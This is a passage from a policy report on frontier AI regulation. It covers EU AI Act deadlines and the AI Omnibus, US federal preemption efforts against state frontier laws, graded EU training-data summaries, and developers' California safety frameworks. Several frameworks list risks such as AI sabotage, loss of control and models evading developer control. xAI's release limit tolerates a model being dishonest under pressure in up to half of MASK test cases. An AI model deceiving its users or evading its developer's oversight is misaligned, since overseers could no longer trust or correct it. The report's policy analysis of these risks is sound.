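New York and Illinois both require the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short plain statement of what happened, so the company could send a single description to all three states. In practice, it would write the description for Thursday's deadline and send it to California twelve days early.

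The first Illinois audit could cover the February model. The Act doesn't specify whether an auditor hired in 2028 should review reports from 2027. Either way, the company has good reason to keep the unredacted version of its model card, because New York and Illinois both require developers to retain redacted information for five years.

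## Attempts to move or cancel the dates

Opponents have time to change a law when it takes effect long after it passes. In the EU, companies asked for a two-year pause, and in 2026 they got a delay for high-risk AI systems but not for GPAI models. In the United States, the Trump administration spent a year trying to override state AI laws, but by early December 2026 it had not stopped or postponed any of the three frontier laws.

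### The campaign to "stop the clock"

On 3 July 2025, 30 days before the GPAI duties began, nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised "grace period"*. They wanted it to cover both GPAI models and high-risk systems. In passages quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, they complained that the GPAI duties were about to start while the Code of Practice was still unpublished.

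A coalition of 110 companies from many industries sponsored the letter, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) reports that Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two European model developers, also joined the call. They had more at stake in August than most companies because they build models.

The Commission refused the next day. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to oppose any delay (EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025)). The Code's publication on 10 July removed the main complaint about GPAI models from the signatories who had asked for a delay.

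The request had little chance of success for GPAI models. The Act itself sets the start dates, so the Commission could only propose new ones to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The changes it proposed that November took eight months to become law. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* reports that Henna Virkkunen had said she would decide by the end of August whether to seek a pause if standards and guidelines were not ready. The GPAI duties would already apply by then. In July the Commission could offer leniency at most, and it promised some to companies that signed the Code.

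### What the AI Omnibus moved

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before 2 August, when the main high-risk rules would have started. If the legislators had missed that date, those rules would have applied until the new dates became law.

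The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the new dates:

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
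| Marking AI-generated content, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on certain systems that can generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Deadline for legacy GPAI models | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

The four extra months for marking content were probably the most useful change for frontier developers, because the marking rule covers general-purpose systems that generate text, images, audio or video. A company with an older chatbot could use the extra time even though the duties for the model behind it had applied for a year.

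### Why the GPAI dates stayed

In the preamble, the legislators give two reasons for delaying the high-risk rules: the technical standards were not ready on time, and neither were the national authorities that would supervise companies. Neither reason applies to GPAI models, because their providers had the Code and the Commission supervises them itself.

Timing probably mattered too, because the GPAI duties had already applied for more than three months when the Commission made its proposal. To postpone them, the legislators would have had to suspend rules that some providers had already spent money complying with.

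That does not explain why they left the enforcement date unchanged, since in November 2025 it was still more than eight months away. The preamble gives no specific reason. But the Omnibus also gave the AI Office wider authority over AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same corporate group, and called for the office to have enough staff. Postponing the office's powers over the models themselves would have fitted badly with that expansion.

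The Omnibus did change one GPAI rule. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a binding implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Code therefore remains voluntary.

### Executive action against state laws

In US law, *preemption* means that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt a state law by passing a statute, and a court can block a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. State AI laws therefore stay enforceable unless Congress or a court acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains.

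Congress had already rejected proposals for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. California's law was three weeks from its start, and Governor Hochul had not yet signed New York's. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains four measures that could affect frontier disclosure laws:

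- The Attorney General must set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, which protects free speech.
- After that list appears, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
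- Federal agencies must consider withholding some grants from states with such laws unless they agree not to enforce them while they receive the money.

The grant condition would work much like the EU's pre-enforcement year. If New York accepted the condition, developers would still have to provide the required documents from 1 January 2027, but the state could not seek penalties until the grant ended.

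The task force is likely to argue that state laws conflict with existing federal regulations or burden trade between states, according to LawAI. Two Republican members of Congress made a version of the second argument in February 2026, when they asked the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act on its list. They said the law would make New York a "de facto national regulator", as S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) reports. This argument is weaker now that New York has copied most of California's rules, because a developer can use the same framework and model card in both states.

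The free-speech argument may be more dangerous to these laws because they mostly require developers to publish information. A state could reply that most of this information is factual and that large developers were already publishing much of it. That reply is weaker when a developer must publish its own judgement of how likely a catastrophe is.

The main test so far has been Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Governor Jared Polis then signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A lawsuit can therefore help change a state law without winning in court. But the suits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's legislature had its own doubts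 about the Act and had already postponed it once.

In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal consumer law would override state laws like Colorado's. The executive order had asked for a statement on laws that force AI models to change truthful outputs. This argument applies poorly to the frontier laws, which require companies to publish documents, not to change their models' outputs.

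On 1 June 2026 the White House issued another order, on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. The administration also began drafting a system for testing the most capable models' cyber abilities, according to OpenAI's chief lobbyist (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI had begun to take them more seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, according to Bullock (2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

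### The bills in Congress

Congress posed the greater threat to the state laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft as offering federal rules for AI in exchange for a three-year override of state ones. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year but freeze state laws on AI development, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

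Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but argues that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. If Congress had passed a three-year freeze in early 2027 that covered existing laws, Illinois's framework and audit duties could not have started until 2030.

A later bill from the same two sponsors, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the frontier laws. If "new" means created after the federal law, existing state duties would survive, but New York might be unable to add reporting rules. If it means any obligation beyond the federal ones, parts of all three laws could be preempted.

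On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different approach called *floor preemption*. States could keep rules that protect people more than the federal law does, but the federal law would override weaker ones. If the federal law allowed 15 days for an incident report, New York could keep its 72-hour limit. Comparing whole laws would be harder, because one state might have faster reporting and another might have stronger whistleblower protections.

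Senate negotiators were working on their own draft in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state frontier rules if they volunteered their models for federal review (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules*, 2025). By May 2026, with Congress deadlocked, it was instead lobbying states to pass similar laws that the industry could accept, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*.

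In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the common requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, add federal testing of the most capable models, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". In September it asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before the end of the session.

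OpenAI proposed preempting state laws only once a federal framework was in place, so its plan would replace the January duties with similar federal ones. It could also stop states from going further.

However, the plan would have narrowed the states' incident-reporting duty, because OpenAI wanted companies to report only incidents involving deployed models. OpenAI reversed that position in its August request to California, after the Hugging Face attack.

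The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* criticises the plan, arguing that a rich laboratory already meets the rules while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. That concern is fair if the rules apply to everyone, but less so if Congress keeps the states' $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties.

### Is the January 2027 start at risk?

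| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive order of December 2025 | In force, but cannot override a state law by itself |
| Justice Department suit against Colorado | Colorado replaced the law before a ruling |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Issued, but cannot override a state law by itself |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, not enacted |
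| Senate draft | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Not enacted; its sponsors are rewriting the preemption clause |

Congress would have to pass a preemption law within four weeks to stop the New York and Illinois laws from taking effect on time. That looks very unlikely. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the new version of the leading bill would protect stronger state rules. Lawmakers could still attach a preemption clause to a larger bill, but they had not done so by early December.

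A court could act faster by issuing a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while a case continues, if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer serious harm. Broadband Breakfast's account of the year's preemption fights mentions suits over Colorado's law but none over the three frontier laws. New York has also shown no sign of a delay, since it opened registration and announced an enforcement unit in November.

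The biggest developers are unlikely to sue, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. The Justice Department or xAI still could, even after 1 January, when companies could point to actual costs. The January start therefore looks safe, but the duties that begin then are less certain to last through 2027. The Illinois framework and audit requirements are the most vulnerable, because Congress and the courts have another year to act before those requirements begin.

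### Should a developer prepare early or wait?

Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that companies complying with a state law should continue until a court blocks it. Anthony Habayeb called waiting for regulatory clarity the biggest mistake companies make, but he has an interest in that advice because he runs Monitaur, which sells AI governance products. Both men were talking about AI laws in general, not about frontier developers.

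Whether a company saves money by waiting to prepare depends on how likely the law is to start on time and how much extra the company would lose if it did. Suppose preparing now costs $200,000. Waiting costs nothing if lawmakers cancel the date, but $1.2 million if the law starts on time, because the company still has to spend the $200,000 and loses another $1 million to penalties and rushed work. Waiting is then cheaper on average only if the chance that the law starts on time is below one in six. If the extra loss is just $200,000, waiting is cheaper whenever that chance is below one in two.

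It makes sense for large developers to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws, which will probably take effect in January. These developers already have most of the documents because of California's law, so little extra work remains. That work might still be useful if federal law preempts the state laws, since OpenAI's plan and the FRONTIER Act both cover much of the same ground.

Waiting makes more sense when preparation is expensive and the rules are unfinished. A company that finished preparing for the EU's main high-risk rules in August 2026 was 16 months early and may have to redo some of the work when the standards arrive. Any developer that began work on New York's first text before the legislature replaced it faced a similar problem on a smaller scale.

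OpenAI has spent money and political effort on getting more states to adopt the requirements, which suggests that it expects them to survive in some form. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not said publicly when it began preparing for the January dates.

A developer should keep records of training data and safety tests from the start, because it may be unable to recreate them later, but it can wait longer to design its first Illinois audit. OpenAI's blueprint would have a federal body certify outside assessors and set standards for them, so a company that builds its own audit method in early 2027 might have to replace it before the Illinois duty begins.

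## The first EU filings

The campaign to delay the EU's GPAI duties failed, so every provider that released a new model from 2 August 2025 had to produce a set of documents immediately. Only the summary of training content has to be public. The rest go to the AI Office or business customers, or stay in the company's files, so outsiders must judge the first EU filings mostly from the training summaries.

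### What providers had to produce

| Document | Who owes it | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | Providers of such models | Within two weeks of the model meeting the compute threshold, or of the provider learning that it will | AI Office |
| Technical documentation | All providers, except for some open-source models | Ready by release and sent on request | AI Office |
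| Information for companies that build on the model | All providers, except for some open-source models | By release | Those companies |
| Copyright policy | All providers | In place by release | The company, unless it chooses to publish the policy |
| Training summary | All providers | By release, with updates after further training | Everyone |
| Safety and Security Framework | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter that have systemic-risk models | Approved at least two weeks before release and sent within five business days of approval | AI Office |
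| Model Report | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter, for each systemic-risk model | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office |

In its notification, a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it meets the threshold. According to the European Commission's published answers, the heavier duties still apply until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

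The Code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies what the framework and the Model Report must contain. In the framework, a developer defines risk tiers based on what its models can do and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The developer also forecasts when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The Model Report contains the developer's justification for releasing the model, test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and plans for developing the model over the next six months.

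Suppose a signatory notifies the AI Office on Monday 5 January 2026 and plans to release its model on Monday 9 February. The Code sets two deadlines for approving the framework, four weeks after notification (2 February) and two weeks before release (26 January), and the signatory must meet the earlier one. If it approves the framework on 26 January, it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy by 2 February and the Model Report by 9 February.

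The Code lets the company delay its Model Report if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company could then send an interim report on release day and the full one by 2 March. The interim report must justify the release and describe any material change in the risk landscape, but the detailed test results can be left for the full report. The AI Office might therefore not see those results until customers had been using the model for three weeks. The Code never requires a developer to wait for the office's approval.

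These deadlines worked poorly for the first releases under the Act. If GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, was a new model, OpenAI should have approved its framework by 24 July, nine days before the duties began. This mattered less because the Commission promised to be patient with signatories in the first year.

After the first filing, a signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months and update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update in a few cases, such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one is due in less than a month. A signatory that filed its first Model Report in August 2025 should have sent an update by February 2026 unless an exception applied.

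The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- Critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted: two days
- Cybersecurity is seriously breached: five days
- Someone dies: ten days
- People's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment suffer serious harm: 15 days

California has no separate category for cybersecurity breaches, and a California official said the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable. In the EU, an attack like that could require a report to the AI Office within five days if the AI Act covers the model involved.

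### Who signed the Code and who refused

Providers can sign the Code at any time, but the European Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025. On that day it named the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews (*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). Bertuzzi (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025) reports that Anthropic and xAI had also signed.

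The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, down from 28 in an early version of the list. Eight little-known names, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, no longer appear, and AI Studio Delta is new. The Commission gives no reason for the changes. No major developer left, and no major Chinese developer is on either version.

Most signatories will probably never have to send a framework or a Model Report. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

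xAI signed only the safety chapter. It has the same commitments as other signatories to send a framework and Model Reports, but it must find its own way to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PPC Land. He has a point about the level of detail, since the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the six-month development plans and random test samples come from the Code. Providers that refuse to sign must still meet their duties under the Act.

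Meta did not sign the Code, so the Code's fixed deadlines do not apply to it. It should still tell the AI Office how it intends to comply, and it has to persuade the European Commission that its own approach works. It must also publish training summaries, and has done so for Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Glimmer.

### Five training summaries in five months

There is no official register of training summaries. Maynard's *EU AI Act*, a dataset of early summaries, notes that each provider publishes its own in its own format. Maynard found several only by working backwards from an academic survey and model cards.

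The first systematic search for public summaries of training content, reported in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish them began. They came from four providers, all with small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*.

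The researchers scored each summary for *transparency*, meaning how clearly and completely the provider had given the required information, and for *usefulness*, meaning whether people such as copyright holders could find, understand and act on it. They divided the template into sections and wrote 242 checks, such as whether a provider links to the summary of any model it built on. The checks are weighted from 1 for the least important to 25 for the most important. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* explains how the weighted scores become grades. An A+ starts at 95%, a C+ at 60% and a D+ at 40%, and anything below 25% is an F.

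*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports grades for five training data summaries, none of them from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The best summary, for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, got straight A's. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model was the only one to fail.

The researchers argue that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded laboratories can too. Their argument is convincing on cost but less so on risk. A developer that trained mainly on open datasets can list them without giving away a trade secret or helping someone sue it, while a company that scraped much of the web has more to lose. That risk may explain why the largest developers were slow, but the Act makes no exemption for it.

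### Summaries before and after 2 August 2026

Many more summaries appeared by the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the study's authors work, has kept counting them.

| Date of count | Summaries found | Models that appeared to lack a required summary |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | No figure |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Later in 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September | 80 | 46 |

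The number of summaries and the number of apparent gaps both doubled after the August count. Summaries fell from about 66% of the combined total to 63%. This share is only a rough measure of compliance, because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of gaps preliminary. The later figure also includes summaries of Microsoft's older Phi models, which were not due until August 2027.

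OpenAI's summaries allow a direct comparison between the two periods.

| Model | Release date | Date of summary | Timing | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days late | 66% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 64 days late | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | One day early | 66% | 47% |

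OpenAI began completing its summaries on time, but they did not become more informative. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives the same scores to the summary OpenAI completed three days before enforcement and the one it completed a month after.

Much of the text is the same too. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the most relevant websites only by category, such as academic repositories and government resources, in the same words as the company's GPT-5.2 summary. Both name only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and neither gives the version used.

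The differences mostly concern the models. GPT-6 Astra's training data included more than 1 million hours of video, while GPT-5.2's included between 10,000 and 1 million hours. OpenAI collected web data until May 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and until August 2025 for GPT-5.2. It says this collection began in about March 2013 for GPT-6 Astra and about 2018 for GPT-5.2, but does not explain the difference.

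Anthropic's scores hardly changed either. Its summary for Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57% for transparency and 48% for usefulness, while the one for Claude Haiku 5.5, a later model, scored 60% and 49%. None of the graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI earned above a C+ for either quality.

The clearest change after August was among Chinese developers. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one, MiniMax. Its later list also includes summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. These appeared on the list after the Commission sent its first requests for information, but the timing alone does not show that the requests prompted them.

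### The models still without a summary

Google has the most models on the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries, with 14 of the 46. Anthropic has six, and OpenAI, IBM and Black Forest Labs have four each.

Anthropic seems to have started with its newer models. The lab found summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, but none for six earlier ones, from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic may have a legal excuse for some of these. For example, if Claude Opus 4.1 came from the same pre-training run as a model released before August 2025, Anthropic could argue that its summary is not due until 2027. OpenAI went back and wrote a summary for GPT-5.2, but is still missing others, including those for GPT-5.6 Sol and its video model Sora 2.

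All 46 models come from companies that signed the Code, so signing clearly did not guarantee a summary for every model. This does not mean that signatories comply less than other companies. The lab has probably not assessed models from Alibaba and Moonshot, two major Chinese developers that have not signed, since neither company appears among the published or missing summaries.

Some of the missing summaries may exist but be hard to find. The lab's researchers came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's dedicated pages almost by accident, and found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act. The European Commission wants each summary to be clearly visible on the provider's website and available wherever the provider distributes the model. A summary that specialists struggle to find does not meet that standard, even if the provider published it on time.

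### Why the summaries reveal so little

Some of the vagueness comes from the template, which has only three size ranges for text. The largest covers anything above 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so a developer that used 15 trillion would tick the same box as one that used 100 trillion.

In August the lab reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled, so a newspaper publisher cannot tell from a summary whether a developer scraped its site. The developers are responsible for this omission, because the template asks them to list the domains they scraped most.

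Trade secrecy is a weak justification for leaving out this list. Open Future argued in December 2025 that the major developers all train on roughly the same public data, so their lists would be nearly identical. If so, competitors would learn little from them. The lists could help copyright holders prove in court that a developer had used their content, which may be a stronger reason for leaving them out.

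Cautious wording is another problem. Microsoft writes that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, and OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" several kinds of filter. A reader cannot tell what either company did for a particular model from these phrases.

The grades depend on weights the researchers chose themselves and on the assumption that a provider's statements are correct unless the summary contradicts itself. A high grade therefore doesn't prove that a summary is true. A low grade suggests a possible breach of Article 53, but only the Commission and the courts can decide whether there was one.

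### What only the AI Office knows

Much less is known about the safety filings. In its account of the year before enforcement, the European Commission does not say how many notifications, frameworks, Model Reports or incident reports the AI Office received, or which companies sent them.

This leaves basic questions about the first filings unanswered:

- whether each developer notified the AI Office within two weeks
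- whether signatories approved their frameworks before their first releases
- how often they used the 15-day delay for a Model Report
- whether Meta has explained how it intends to comply, and whether the Commission found its explanation adequate
- whether any provider has argued that its model should not count as a systemic risk

The training summaries do not help outsiders determine whether a model passes the 10^25 training-compute threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that rule, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens passes the threshold at about 167 billion parameters. OpenAI discloses that it trained GPT-5.2 on more than 10 trillion tokens, but the template does not require providers to disclose the number of parameters. The leading models almost certainly pass the threshold, but outsiders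 often cannot tell whether providers of smaller models had to file a notification.

Like California's confidential summaries, a full Model Report could help an attacker, because it describes a developer's security measures and the weaknesses of its safeguards. But the Commission could publish the number of reports it has received without helping attackers.

The Code also allows a signatory to disclose more by submitting its Model Report as a public link. It requires a signatory to publish shortened versions of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the developer makes the initial judgement. Even then, the developer can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken its safeguards. A signatory may therefore comply with the Code without publishing either document.

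Independent evaluators are another possible source. The Code requires signatories to give some of them free access to their most capable models, and generally bars a signatory from delaying publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days after it learns of them. Their reports can show how a model behaves, but not what the developer told the AI Office about it. The closest public substitutes for the EU filings are the safety frameworks that developers publish on their websites. Several of these also serve as the developers' California frameworks. Only the AI Office and the companies have the unredacted versions, so nobody else can tell how much the public ones leave out.

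## The first California frameworks

Unlike most of the EU safety filings, the first California frameworks are public. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites, but it doesn't require a framework to have a particular title or mention the Act. A developer could write a new framework, revise an existing policy, or leave that policy online unchanged if it covered the required topics.

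Only Anthropic and xAI are known to have published a framework that named SB 53 by 1 January 2026. Microsoft published one in February and OpenAI in May. Google, Meta and Amazon are not known to have said which of their documents serves as their California framework.

### What each company had online

Most of these companies already had a voluntary policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of those that did, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They were the seven in the table below and Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

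| Company | Document | Published | Days from 1 January 2026 | Type | Names SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | 13 before | New | Yes |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025 (date of last update) | 2 before | Revision under a new name | Yes |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 101 before | Older voluntary policy | No known link |
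| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 106 after | Revision | No known link |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | 261 before | Older voluntary policy | No known link |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | 147 after | New | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, version 1 | February 2025 | About 11 months before | Older voluntary policy | No known link |
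| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, revised | February 2026 | 31 to 58 after | Revision | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | By December 2025 | Before | Older voluntary policy | No known link |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 8 April 2026 | 97 after | Revision under a new name | Not in Meta's announcement |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | About 11 months before | Older voluntary policy | No known link |

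A company that never said which document was its California framework didn't necessarily break the law, but it gained little protection by staying silent. If the Attorney General accused Google of breaching its Frontier Safety Framework, Google could hardly reply that the document was only a voluntary policy, because that would be admitting it had no California framework.

Some of these companies may not have needed a framework. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia easily pass the revenue test, but companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can't confirm whether these three pass the compute test. SB 53 doesn't require California to publish a list of covered developers.

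Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic describes much of the framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years.

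xAI (2025) last updated its framework two days before the duties began, and states in it that the document complies with SB 53. METR had listed the company's earlier policy under the name Risk Management Framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, summarised that policy's safeguards against misuse as safety training, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), and filters on inputs and outputs. The California version relies on the same measures, so it looks like a revision.

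xAI is unusual in giving numerical limits for releasing a model:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

A model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would be within xAI's limit. xAI might also release a model that misses a limit, because it writes that the expected benefits of deployment could conceivably outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. Under its similarly loose emergency plan, xAI "may" notify the police and "may" shut the system down if it learns of an imminent threat. SB 53's duty to warn an authority within 24 hours applies regardless of the framework, but such loose wording gives the Attorney General few additional promises to enforce.

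The same file contains xAI's disclosure under AB 2013, a separate California law on training data. xAI says its datasets contain "trillions to tens of trillions" of tokens and lists sources such as public internet data and user data, but it doesn't name any dataset.

In January, the version online was still Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which tracked CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model that evades its developer's control. Microsoft added loss of control, along with harmful manipulation, only in the revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). If Microsoft was already a large frontier developer, its framework probably fell short of SB 53's requirements for at least a month, although the company could argue that its autonomy thresholds covered part of the risk.

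Microsoft's revised framework sets no thresholds for loss of control or manipulation, and Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to evaluate models for them. For each of the three original categories, the framework describes what a model can do at low, medium, high and critical risk, and requires further review and mitigations at the top two levels. It also clarifies that the modified models Microsoft will test include any that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the base model's training compute. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute another company used to train a base model, it assumes 10^25 operations.

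Google published version 3.0 of its framework a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, according to the version history in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* identifies two main changes, both of which make it stricter. Google now starts to assess and mitigate some risks before a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level", the point at which its full safeguards apply. It also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups.

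Meta's older policy gave the company a lot of discretion. The Future of Life Institute noted that it listed examples of mitigations, such as filtering for misuse and releasing a model in stages, but prescribed no fixed set. In April 2026 Meta replaced it with a broader framework, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as more rigorous. The new framework has a section on loss of control, a subject that Meta, like Microsoft, added after SB 53 took effect.

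Amazon seems to have kept its voluntary policy, a framework it presents as a response to the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers were still using the framework to assess a new model in January 2026.

### Why Anthropic kept two documents

Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements", although it could have named its existing Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as its California framework. It kept the RSP, which dates from 2023 and explains when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards, as a voluntary policy.

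In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic explained that it kept its voluntary RSP separate because the RSP should reflect what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. A sensible argument for this is that if every promise a company makes can lead to a $1 million penalty, its lawyers will want to remove the ambitious ones. A separate voluntary document lets the company publish goals it isn't sure it can meet.

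A policy outside the framework also lets the company make promises it can later withdraw without legal consequences, because the duties to follow a framework and to justify material changes don't apply to that policy.

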